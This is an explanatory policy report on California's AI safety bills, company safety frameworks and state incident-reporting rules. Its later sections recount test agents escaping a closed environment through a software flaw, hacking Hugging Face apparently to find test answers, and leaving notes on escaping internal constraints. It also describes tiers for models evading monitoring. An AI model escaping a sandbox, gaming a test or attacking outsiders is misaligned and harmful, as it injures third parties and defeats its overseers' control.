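OpenAI was silent on SB 53, but it wrote to Newsom asking California to follow federal and international safety rules instead of adding its own.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 but wrote that regulators "should have the ability to update rules as needed". Lawmakers had just removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the bill covered.

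Two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 53 in September, while the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless lawmakers made further changes. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee had added outside audits in July despite the industry's objections. Lawmakers removed the audits in September.

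### What the letters leave out

Public letters cover only part of the lobbying. *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), a political newsletter, reported that the largest companies had spent much of the 2024 session "maneuvering in the background" before Meta wrote its letter. OpenAI thanked Wiener's staff for several months of engagement, but it requested no amendments in its only published letter from that August. It may have made specific requests privately, or it may have wanted only to stop the bill.

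Companies also have reason to ask for more than they need. In July 2024, Anthropic promised to support SB 1047 if lawmakers made every change it wanted, and said it might or might not support a bill with only some of them. It later decided that about half of the changes were probably enough. The other requests may still have been sincere, but counting the requests lawmakers refused would exaggerate how dissatisfied the company was.

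Trade groups make it even harder to tell who wanted which changes. Meta opposed the RAISE Act through Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and CCIA, according to the Future of Life Institute. A group's letter may reflect what its most active member wants or a compromise that no member would have written, and a company that says nothing in public can still pay for the opposition. California's lobbying reports list an organization's total spending for the quarter and the bills it lobbied on, but they don't have to break down that spending by bill or describe the changes the organization sought.

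The bills' sponsors also had more influence than the written record shows. SB 1047 already included many of the provisions they wanted when Wiener introduced it, so they had little need to ask for them by letter.

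## Whether company safety frameworks changed because of the bills

Most large American AI companies published a safety framework before any state required one. The dates provide little evidence that SB 1047 was the reason, and fit much better with an international agreement that the companies signed in Seoul. SB 53 had a clearer effect. After it became law, Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate framework for regulators and kept the original as a voluntary policy.

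### When the frameworks appeared

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed these frameworks in 2023. Under them, a developer would decide in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release, or even to keep developing, without stronger protections. Anthropic published the first such policy that September, about five months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, and OpenAI followed in December.

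Wiener circulated an outline of his bill at around the time Anthropic's policy appeared. A connection is possible, but Anthropic's leaders probably started work before the outline was available, since the company later told legislators that they had spent months writing the policy. OpenAI had more time to see the outline before publishing its own framework.

The table sets the frameworks of seven large companies beside the California bills and the main international agreements.

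| Date | Bills and agreements | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | | Anthropic publishes its framework. |
| December 2023 | | OpenAI publishes a trial version. |
| February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047. | |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments. | Google DeepMind publishes its framework. |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047. | |
| February 2025 | Governments meet at the Paris AI summit. | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish frameworks, and xAI publishes a draft. |
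| April 2025 | | OpenAI revises its framework. |
| July 2025 | The EU's Code of Practice becomes final; Wiener adds framework rules to SB 53. | |
| August 2025 | | xAI replaces its draft with a final version. |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53. | |
| December 2025 | | Anthropic publishes a compliance framework. |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect. | |
| February 2026 | | Anthropic revises its voluntary framework. |
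| May 2026 | | OpenAI publishes a compliance framework. |

Two of the seven companies published their first framework before SB 1047 existed, one while the bill was pending, and four after the veto. All seven had a framework by the time Newsom signed SB 53. METR's comparisons show the same growth across the industry. METR compared three policies in August 2024, and its March 2025 update, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), listed twelve.

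The Seoul commitments explain the cluster of frameworks published in February 2025. The companies that signed them promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs within days of the summit. By then Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and the early version of SB 53 contained nothing about frameworks, so a company preparing one only out of fear of California legislation could have stopped.

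All twelve companies on METR's list had signed at Seoul or joined later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names Alibaba and DeepSeek as companies that neither signed nor published a framework. But according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories had published no framework either, IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework about AI that runs on its devices.

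Nine of the eleven American signatories kept the promise to publish a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries. This counts Google DeepMind as American because its parent company is. The prospect of state laws may have contributed to the difference, but American companies also tend to have the largest models and the most critics at home.

SB 1047 could also have influenced company frameworks indirectly, if companies signed the Seoul commitments to persuade legislators that a law was unnecessary. That is plausible for OpenAI or Meta, which opposed the bill, but much less plausible for Naver, a South Korean company, or G42, which is based in Abu Dhabi. Naver and G42 signed the same commitments and published frameworks.

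### The reasons companies gave

An explanation from the companies would be better evidence than the dates. Anthropic named SB 53 when it announced its compliance framework, and traced the framework's contents to its own 2023 policy. OpenAI (2026) gave SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice as reasons for publishing its compliance framework. In the framework itself, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also credits METR's original proposal, international standards and industry practice.

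None of these three documents mentions SB 1047. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it referred to "last year's efforts", but as an example of regulation to avoid. A company might have changed its policy because of SB 1047 without saying so, especially if it was lobbying against the bill at the time. For now, the public explanations support the view that companies wrote down their safety practices first, and an enacted law later required them to do so again.

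### What the voluntary frameworks promised

If SB 1047 had influenced the companies indirectly, some of its requirements should have appeared in their voluntary frameworks. Two comparisons from December 2025 help check this because they cover those frameworks just before SB 53 took effect.

METR updated its comparison that month and looked for nine elements in the twelve policies. All twelve described safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a process for making changes. Eleven covered protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Nine named dangerous abilities that would require stronger protections, and nine said when the company would test its models. Eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven included plans to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Without this step, a dangerous model can look harmless.

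METR also counted nine policies with conditions for stopping a release, including those of all seven companies in the timeline. All seven had therefore promised in some form to hold back a model they could not make safe enough. SB 1047 would have imposed a similar duty and let a court make the final judgment about the risk, but SB 53 dropped that duty. California's law requires less on this point than these companies had already promised, though a company that puts the promise in its compliance framework must keep it.

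METR recorded whether a policy included each element. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom worked at the ratings organization SaferAI, tried to measure how firmly and fully each company had committed. They scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria covered finding risks, analyzing them, reducing them and deciding who is responsible, with equal weight for each area. A company scored zero on a criterion it never mentioned and 100 percent on one it handled in an exemplary way. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored the fourth, and two more checked the results for consistency.

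Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Meta scored 21, Google DeepMind 20, Microsoft and Amazon 18 each, and xAI 16. The median for all twelve companies was 18. These scores are low, but the benchmark was deliberately demanding, and nobody has decades of experience managing frontier models. Still, a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could have improved their frameworks a great deal without inventing anything.

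Several of the weakest areas in the study overlap with what SB 1047 would have required. The bill would have made companies put senior staff in charge of following their frameworks. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits, and SB 1047 would have required outside ones. More than a year after the veto, there was little sign in the companies' policies that the debate over the bill had persuaded them to adopt its stricter ideas voluntarily.

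The scores cover only what companies wrote, so a company with good practices and a short document would score badly, and one with poor practices and a thorough document could score well. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a public report on a model's tests and safeguards, although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. The final version of xAI's framework, published the next month, also dropped specific thresholds from the draft, some of which Grok 4 had exceeded. Yet the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), based on companies' answers to a survey, lists xAI alongside Anthropic as having put most of its framework into practice.

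### A second framework for regulators

Anthropic published its compliance framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. It was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It also describes how the company protects its model weights and responds to safety incidents.

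Anthropic kept its earlier framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be. METR's comparison lists weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research as the risks in the voluntary policy, so the law seems to have given loss of control a more prominent place in the newer framework. But Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary policy because they considered it more comprehensive than the newer one.

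That choice exposes a weakness in SB 53. Anthropic wrote that the law would ensure companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as competition grows. But the law binds a company only to its compliance framework, and the company can leave its more demanding promises in a separate voluntary policy. Anthropic released a new version of its voluntary policy in February 2026, two months after making this argument. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommended that it reverse some of the changes. SB 53 gave the state little say over the revision, though its ban on misleading safety statements could still apply if the company lied about following the policy.

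On 28 May 2026, OpenAI also kept its framework for legal compliance separate from its existing policy. It wrote that the new framework was meant to satisfy the "baseline legal requirements" of frontier AI laws, while the existing policy would remain the foundation of its approach and could go further.

The other companies' responses are harder to compare. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It said the industry's frameworks still had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who makes decisions. The institute did not mention Microsoft or Amazon in that finding, but neither was among the eight companies in its 2025 comparison, so the omission is poor evidence that they published nothing.

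### Loss of control in OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's two frameworks show in more detail what the law added. Its voluntary *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said it set this threshold high to focus on the worst risks, and that its safeguards also address smaller ones. Its compliance framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, close to the definition in SB 53.

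If an OpenAI model escaped human control and stole $2 billion in a single operation, the theft would fall far below the company's voluntary threshold for severe harm, but its compliance framework would cover it.

The voluntary framework has three main categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI had not ignored other ways of losing control. Stelling and colleagues gave it credit for listing several warning signs separately, including models that replicate themselves or deliberately underperform on tests. But it did not have a full set of levels for judging how close a model had come to escaping human control, and the compliance framework provides one:

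- At tier 1, a model can complete complex tasks but falls short of an expert, and it deceives people only in narrow situations that testers have set up.
- At tier 2, it can work like an expert on long projects and reliably avoid detection in a variety of tests, including when people monitor its written reasoning.
- At tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control.

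This addition is real but tentative. OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory", except for the parts about self-improvement. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but it doesn't give a number for those levels or list the safeguards each tier requires.

For biological weapons, the law had much less effect. The top two tiers in the compliance framework repeat the voluntary framework's thresholds word for word. The written definition of severe harm now includes much smaller harms, but a model has to be just as capable as before to reach those tiers.

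The wording of the compliance framework also gives a fairly good idea of where its parts came from.

| Part of OpenAI's compliance framework | Closest earlier text |
|---|---|
| Top two tiers for biological and chemical weapons | OpenAI's voluntary framework |
| More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | SB 53, which also counts serious injuries |
| Loss of control as an inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | EU Code of Practice |
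| Loss of control as conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft by a human | SB 53 |
| Harmful manipulation as a category of risk | EU Code of Practice |
| Measurable tiers of risk | EU Code of Practice; SB 53 makes tiers optional |
| Risks from internal use when a model circumvents oversight | SB 53 |
| Publication of changes, with reasons, within 30 days | SB 53 |

One of these phrases dates back to SB 1047, whose definition of critical harm included damage by a model that acted with little human oversight and whose conduct would have been a crime "if committed by a human". SB 53 kept the idea and named particular crimes, and OpenAI then copied the list into its framework. This is the clearest link between the failed bill and a company's policy, but because SB 53 became law, it does not show that OpenAI would have adopted the idea from SB 1047 alone.

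### The Midas Project's allegations

The first public test of whether a company could ignore its safety framework came in February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules. OpenAI had not yet published its compliance framework, so the dispute concerned its voluntary one. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) described the commitments in the voluntary framework as legally binding under SB 53.

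OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and rated it "High" for cybersecurity risk. Under its Preparedness Framework, that rating could require extra protections against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, had pointed out that cybersecurity was the only category with this consequence. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put the protections in place before the release.

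OpenAI replied that it needed the protections only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified what it meant in the safety report it released with GPT-5.3-Codex. The company's tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy in the model.

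Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which had sponsored SB 53, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not be sure about the model's autonomy, and that it should have settled any confusion before the release. The second argument is stronger, because SB 53 lets companies revise their frameworks and OpenAI could have rewritten the sentence in advance with little effort.

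OpenAI also treated its uncertainty inconsistently in its safety report, the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*. The company wrote that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the "High" cybersecurity threshold but was applying the associated safeguards anyway. It had no definitive test of long-range autonomy either, but in that case it relied on substitute tests and decided that the extra protections were unnecessary.

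The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a fine or a lawsuit over GPT-5.3-Codex, and no court had decided whose reading was right. SB 53 makes a company's commitments enforceable but does not require them to be clear. The episode illustrates a problem that Stelling and colleagues had identified two months earlier, that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them.

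The Midas Project made further accusations in September, this time based on the new compliance framework. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not published risk tiers for three releases since May, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed the models under its voluntary framework, which the Midas Project says does not assess loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied with the law.

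OpenAI can partly defend the missing tiers because it promised to use them only "where appropriate and practicable". Saying nothing about loss of control would be harder to defend, because OpenAI wrote in its compliance framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of that risk. SB 53 requires the company to publish summaries of the assessments that its framework calls for.

### The lawsuit over the July attack

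California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but over a different matter. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reported that the state blamed inadequate monitoring and safeguards and accused OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and his office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

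The state's main accusation resembles the one that SB 53 was designed to make possible. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attorney general alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its precautions. OpenAI's compliance framework promises that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in a closed environment with limited access to the outside. The July attack suggests that this protection failed, but that does not necessarily mean OpenAI broke its promise.

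The complaint's first page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. SB 53 could still play a role, since the state can use the unfair competition law against a business that has violated another statute. The older laws would have been available even if the legislature had never passed SB 53.

The attack also changed OpenAI's position more visibly than any bill had. In August the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). The outlet also reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules because of an earlier breakout by its agents. Because these incidents could also explain changes in the next version of OpenAI's framework, those changes alone won't show that state bills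 had an effect.

### California's influence and Europe's

The main alternative to California's law as an explanation for companies' existing compliance frameworks is EU regulation. The EU Code of Practice lets developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must give the EU's AI Office, which regulates their models, a framework that meets detailed criteria. The European Commission could not impose fines under the Act's rules for these models until August 2026, seven months after SB 53 took effect.

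Anthropic's framework looks like a response to California's SB 53. The company published it just before the law's deadline, and the announcement named only that law, apart from a general reference to other regulations. The framework's list of risks also leaves out harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in elections. The EU Code requires companies to consider that risk, but SB 53 does not.

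OpenAI's case is different. It published its framework almost five months after SB 53 took effect and about nine weeks before the EU could begin issuing fines. The framework uses the EU Code's four risk categories and much of its structure. In 2025 OpenAI had asked Newsom to let developers satisfy state rules by signing the Code, which suggests it already expected to organize its compliance around it.

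Companies could also adapt METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample that drew mainly on the EU Code. METR based an older version on a March 2025 draft of the Code, before SB 53 contained any framework rules. If companies used this sample, their frameworks would resemble the EU Code even if a California deadline had prompted them to start writing.

California probably had more influence on whether companies published their frameworks than on what the frameworks contained. SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish its framework. A company that signs the EU Code sends its full framework to regulators, but has to publish a summary only where one is needed to manage the risks. OpenAI describes its compliance framework as the public summary of a separate European document. The French company Mistral AI signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU Code, yet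 METR still lists it among the companies with no published framework. Mistral may not have a model large enough to need one under the Code, so its example is weak evidence at best.

Better evidence could come from several places:

- Meta refused to sign the EU Code in 2025. If its latest framework follows SB 53's definitions and leaves out the Code's extra categories, California is the likelier cause. The test is imperfect because the AI Act applies to Meta whether or not it signed.
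- The full frameworks that companies gave the AI Office would show which promises they made only to European regulators. OpenAI already limits some duties to Europe in its public version, including a plan to correct any failure to follow the Code.
- Dated drafts would show what a company had written before July 2025, when the Code became final and Wiener added framework rules to SB 53.
- Emails between a company's lawyers and its safety staff might show which law they were discussing when they added a particular clause.

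The lawsuit against OpenAI could bring some of these records into court. According to the complaint, the company has so far answered the state's subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

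## How incident reporting rules developed

After SB 1047 failed, New York and Illinois adopted its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, as did the FRONTIER Act, a bill that House members introduced in July 2026. California's current law defines incidents more narrowly than SB 1047 did. SB 1047 covered near misses, but under the current law most incidents count only if someone is hurt. This difference mattered in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems and California's law apparently did not require OpenAI to tell anyone.

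### What counts as an incident

In the text that the California Legislature passed in 2024, an incident was something that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways:

- The model acted on its own, "other than at the request of a user".
- The model's weights escaped, or someone stole, leaked, misused or gained unauthorized access to them.
- Technical or administrative controls suffered a "critical failure".
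- Someone used the model without permission to cause critical harm or help cause it.

Nobody had to be hurt, and the rule applied whether or not the developer had released the model.

New York legislators used nearly the same list in the version of the RAISE Act that they passed in June 2025, with one useful change. Under SB 1047, an incident had to increase the risk. Under the New York bill, it had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk", according to the copy in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). New York's wording is better for near misses, because a safeguard failure that the developer fixes the same day may have revealed a danger without adding to it.

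SB 53 also began with a broad definition, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described in July 2025. The amendments of 5 September narrowed it so that some categories covered only incidents "that actually result in harm", according to the committee's September analysis.

| Event | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorized access to model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
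| The developer loses control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this | Always reportable | Reportable if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
| A catastrophic risk materializes | Reportable; the threshold was more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Reportable; the casualty threshold is now more than 50 |

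If thieves copied the weights of the newest model from Alder, the invented large developer, SB 1047 would probably have given Alder 72 hours to report the theft. The July version of SB 53 would have given it 15 days. The version Newsom signed doesn't require a report until the theft leads to a death or an injury, which may be months later.

That result is hard to reconcile with the law's stated purpose. The legislature says in the preamble, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that reports should keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", but only the clause on deceptive models clearly covers a risk that has not yet hurt anyone.

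California's narrower approach then spread to Illinois and New York. The Illinois law has the same four categories of incident, with the same conditions about death and injury, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. New York's rewrite replaced the June version's "safety incident" with California's term, "critical safety incident". It also uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, according to the firm's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

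This is good evidence for the lock-in effect that CSIS described, in which other states settle on whatever California has enacted. It is weaker evidence that the veto of SB 1047 led to the narrower definition, because Wiener was still proposing a broad one ten months after the veto and lost it in the negotiations over SB 53.

The FRONTIER Act would go back to covering near misses. A developer would have to report unauthorized access to model weights, loss of control of a model, or a model's deception of its developer, even if no harm followed.

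### How fast, and to whom

| Text | Who must report | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Developers of models above its size and cost thresholds | Attorney general | 72 hours |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Developers with over $100 million in total computing costs | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | 72 hours |
| SB 53 | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
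| RAISE Act, rewritten | All frontier developers | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | All frontier developers | State emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it and have models with systemic risk | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators | 2 to 15 days |
| FRONTIER Act | All frontier developers | Department of Commerce | 72 hours; 15 days in an earlier draft |

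CSIS describes the EU Code's deadlines as tiered by severity. The Code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

The 72-hour deadline is weak evidence that SB 1047 influenced the later texts, because other laws use it too. Companies in the EU have 72 hours to report a breach of personal data, and a 2022 US law set the same limit for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The shared wording is better evidence, because drafters probably wouldn't have arrived at the same whole phrase separately. Under SB 1047, the 72 hours could start when a developer learned "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. New York's June version has the same phrase, and so does the rewritten act, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance.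 Morrison Foerster also uses the phrase to describe the Illinois law.

The starting point of a reporting deadline can matter as much as its length. Governor Hochul's memo on signing the RAISE Act, as quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, counts the 72 hours from a company's "determination that a critical safety incident has occurred". A company could postpone the deadline by taking longer to decide whether an incident had occurred.

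Suppose one of Alder's agents escapes and injures someone. On Monday morning, Alder's engineers find records that leave little doubt about what happened, but its lawyers do not call it a critical safety incident until Friday morning. A report would be due in Illinois by Thursday morning. Under the wording of Hochul's memo, Alder would have until the following Monday. The final New York act includes both starting points, joined by "or", and its reporting clause does not specify which one controls. California would give Alder 15 days from "discovering" the incident.

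The later laws in California, New York and Illinois require faster reporting than SB 1047 in one situation. When an incident puts people in imminent danger of being killed or seriously hurt, the developer has 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority. California's Assembly committee had proposed this rule in July 2025, and SB 1047 had no similar rule. Under California's statute, the warning goes to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police, although National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) presents the 24 hours as a shorter deadline for notifying the Office of Emergency Services.

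The reports can be short. All three states ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Hochul's memo also allowed a developer to explain the limits of what it knows when an unrelated party had modified the model. This matters mostly for companies that let others download their models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

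On 3 August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in 14 other states sent OpenAI a letter about the July incident. By their account, OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of an agent that ran on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. The agent was supposed to stay in a closed environment with no internet access. It got out through a software flaw and spent several days breaking into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. It also used logins found online to get into four other services.

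OpenAI did not notice the intrusion at the time. Hugging Face detected it and reported it to the FBI, and OpenAI worked out only afterwards that its own agent was responsible. Hugging Face published an account, and OpenAI published its own five days later.

The Next Web, citing Politico, wrote that the incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules. The text of SB 53 mostly supports the claim about disclosure, though the point is not clear-cut.

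The category for loss of control fits what happened but requires death or bodily injury, and nobody reported any. The category for catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developers' control. On the natural reading, though, such a risk materializes only when the harm is enormous, and there is no sign that this intrusion cost anything near $1 billion.

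The remaining question is whether the incident counts as deception. An agent that breaks into another company on its own arguably does demonstrate an increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI also could not easily say that the test was designed to provoke the escape, since it wanted the agent to hack only inside the closed environment. But the agent must also have used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer", and exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deception, even if it defeats the developer's controls.

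An earlier event mentioned in the letter comes closer. According to a press report the attorneys general quoted, one agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, about how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. Whether that was deception, and whether it showed enough added risk, depends on details that are not public.

### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

It probably would have, judging only from the text of SB 1047. The bill never took effect, so no court or agency has interpreted it. This conclusion also depends on at least one of the two models having exceeded the bill's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million.

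The attack on Hugging Face fits two of SB 1047's four incident categories. The closed environment and its monitoring were technical controls, and they failed badly enough that an agent spent days attacking another company. The agent also acted "other than at the request of a user", because OpenAI had asked it to solve a test, not to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI might argue that the agent did as it was told, since its instructions were to find complicated ways into computer systems. That argument is weak for the attack on Hugging Face, and it would not change the fact that the controls failed.

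The harder condition is that the incident had to increase the risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm to include at least $500 million in damage from a model that committed serious crimes with little human oversight. The stronger argument is that the intrusion did increase this risk, because a capable hacking agent was loose on the internet without its developer's knowledge. OpenAI could have argued that the intrusion only exposed a weakness, and that the risk fell once the company had fixed it. New York's June version would have avoided this argument, since the intrusion was clearly evidence of a risk.

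The table applies each definition to the same facts, as if every text had been in force in July 2026 and covered at least one of the models.

| Text | Would OpenAI have had to report? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Probably | Whether the incident increased the risk or only revealed it |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Almost certainly | Whether the risk revealed was large enough to count as critical harm |
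| SB 53, July 2025 version | Probably | Whether the cost of dealing with a break-in is damage to "rights in money or property" |
| SB 53 as signed | Probably not | Whether escaping through a software flaw is deception |
| RAISE Act, rewritten | Probably not | The same, if officials read it as they would California's law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably not | The same as in California |
| EU Code of Practice | Possibly | Whether the breach was serious enough, and how far the rules reach models that are not on the European market |
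| FRONTIER Act | Probably | Whether leaving a test environment is a "loss of control" |

The three texts that American legislators wrote before September 2025 would probably have required a report, but the three current state laws probably would not. The amendments to SB 53 that month therefore had a practical drawback, which became visible within a year.

However, a report would not have warned Hugging Face. SB 1047's 72-hour deadline would have started only when OpenAI learned enough to suspect its own agent. SB 1047 and the state laws also direct these reports to government, and their reporting clauses don't require companies to tell the victim. The main benefit would have been to California's attorney general, who would have heard from OpenAI within three days of its discovery instead of depending on what the two companies chose to publish.

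### How officials responded

The 15 attorneys general had to rely on public information. Their letter's account begins "Based on public reporting" and draws on news articles and the two companies' own posts. None of their states had one of the frontier AI laws compared here, so they cited consumer protection and data privacy laws that OpenAI might have broken.

They told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records, including those on earlier intrusions, notes that agents had left for future versions of themselves, and concerns about testing safeguards, and demanded that it not punish whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop all internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it could run them safely. That would have gone further than SB 53, which lets a company decide how to test its models as long as it follows its own framework.

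The OpenAI agent escaped from an internal test, but *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, said OpenAI had "released" the experimental model. The mistake is understandable, because people tend to assume that a model can harm outsiders only after its developer releases it.

California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued in November. Even a prompt incident report would not have replaced the subpoena, since SB 53 requires little more than a short description of the incident. Under SB 1047, he could also have requested the company's full safety framework and its latest audit report, then compared them with what had happened.

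The FRONTIER Act appeared on 23 July, within days of OpenAI's disclosure of the intrusion. It set a 72-hour reporting deadline, down from 15 days in a discussion draft from early June. The sponsors may well have shortened the deadline before the disclosure, since they had spent seven weeks revising the draft and New York and Illinois had already chosen 72 hours. The intrusion probably made the bill easier to promote.

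### What OpenAI asked California to change

On 21 August, OpenAI's global affairs team published a post on LinkedIn that asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major AI lab to do so, according to The Next Web. It made three requests:

- The law should cover frontier models while developers are still training or evaluating them.
- Developers should have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and "compromise the third party's confidential information".
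- Developers should have to maintain stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models can't get around internal controls.

The monitoring request best fits the failure in July, when the victim noticed the attack before OpenAI did. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they identify critical safety incidents, but sets no standard for how well they must identify them.

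The request to cover unreleased models is more puzzling, because SB 53's incident reporting rule already appears to include them. The rule applies to any incident "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models, and the report form must include a question about internal use. The request would close a gap for models early in training, which may not yet have passed the threshold of 10^26 operations. But the Hugging Face intrusion seems to have fallen outside California's law because nobody was injured, not because OpenAI had yet to release one of the models.

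OpenAI's definition of a serious incident does not depend on injury or a large financial loss, so it would fix that problem if developers also had to report what their monitoring found. The accounts of the post do not make clear whether OpenAI wanted that requirement. The definition might also exclude an incident in which an agent shut down a hospital's scheduling system without exposing confidential information. SB 1047's clause on failed controls could have covered that case.

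Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, objected that monitoring and security costs could create a "moat" that protects large developers from smaller competitors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). He accepted that more capable models might need these protections. OpenAI had told Newsom a year earlier that large firms could absorb compliance costs and "early-stage teams often cannot". Lawmakers could address much of Kimura's objection by applying the new duties only to large frontier developers, as SB 53 already does with safety frameworks.

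OpenAI had taken no public position on SB 53 itself, although Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the company had lobbied against the bill, and The Next Web called it a law OpenAI "once fought". OpenAI now described itself as a supporter, which Nathan Calvin of Encode AI found "a little funny". But he welcomed the proposal, because many policymakers still did not realize that a model could be dangerous before its release.

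The post came ten days before California's legislative session ended, and Politico doubted there was enough time to change the law. Newsom's office and Wiener's spokesperson did not respond to Politico's questions. Any amendment that missed the deadline would have to wait for the new legislature in 2027. The state's clearest response was its attorney general's lawsuit over what OpenAI had already done.

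### What California's reports show so far

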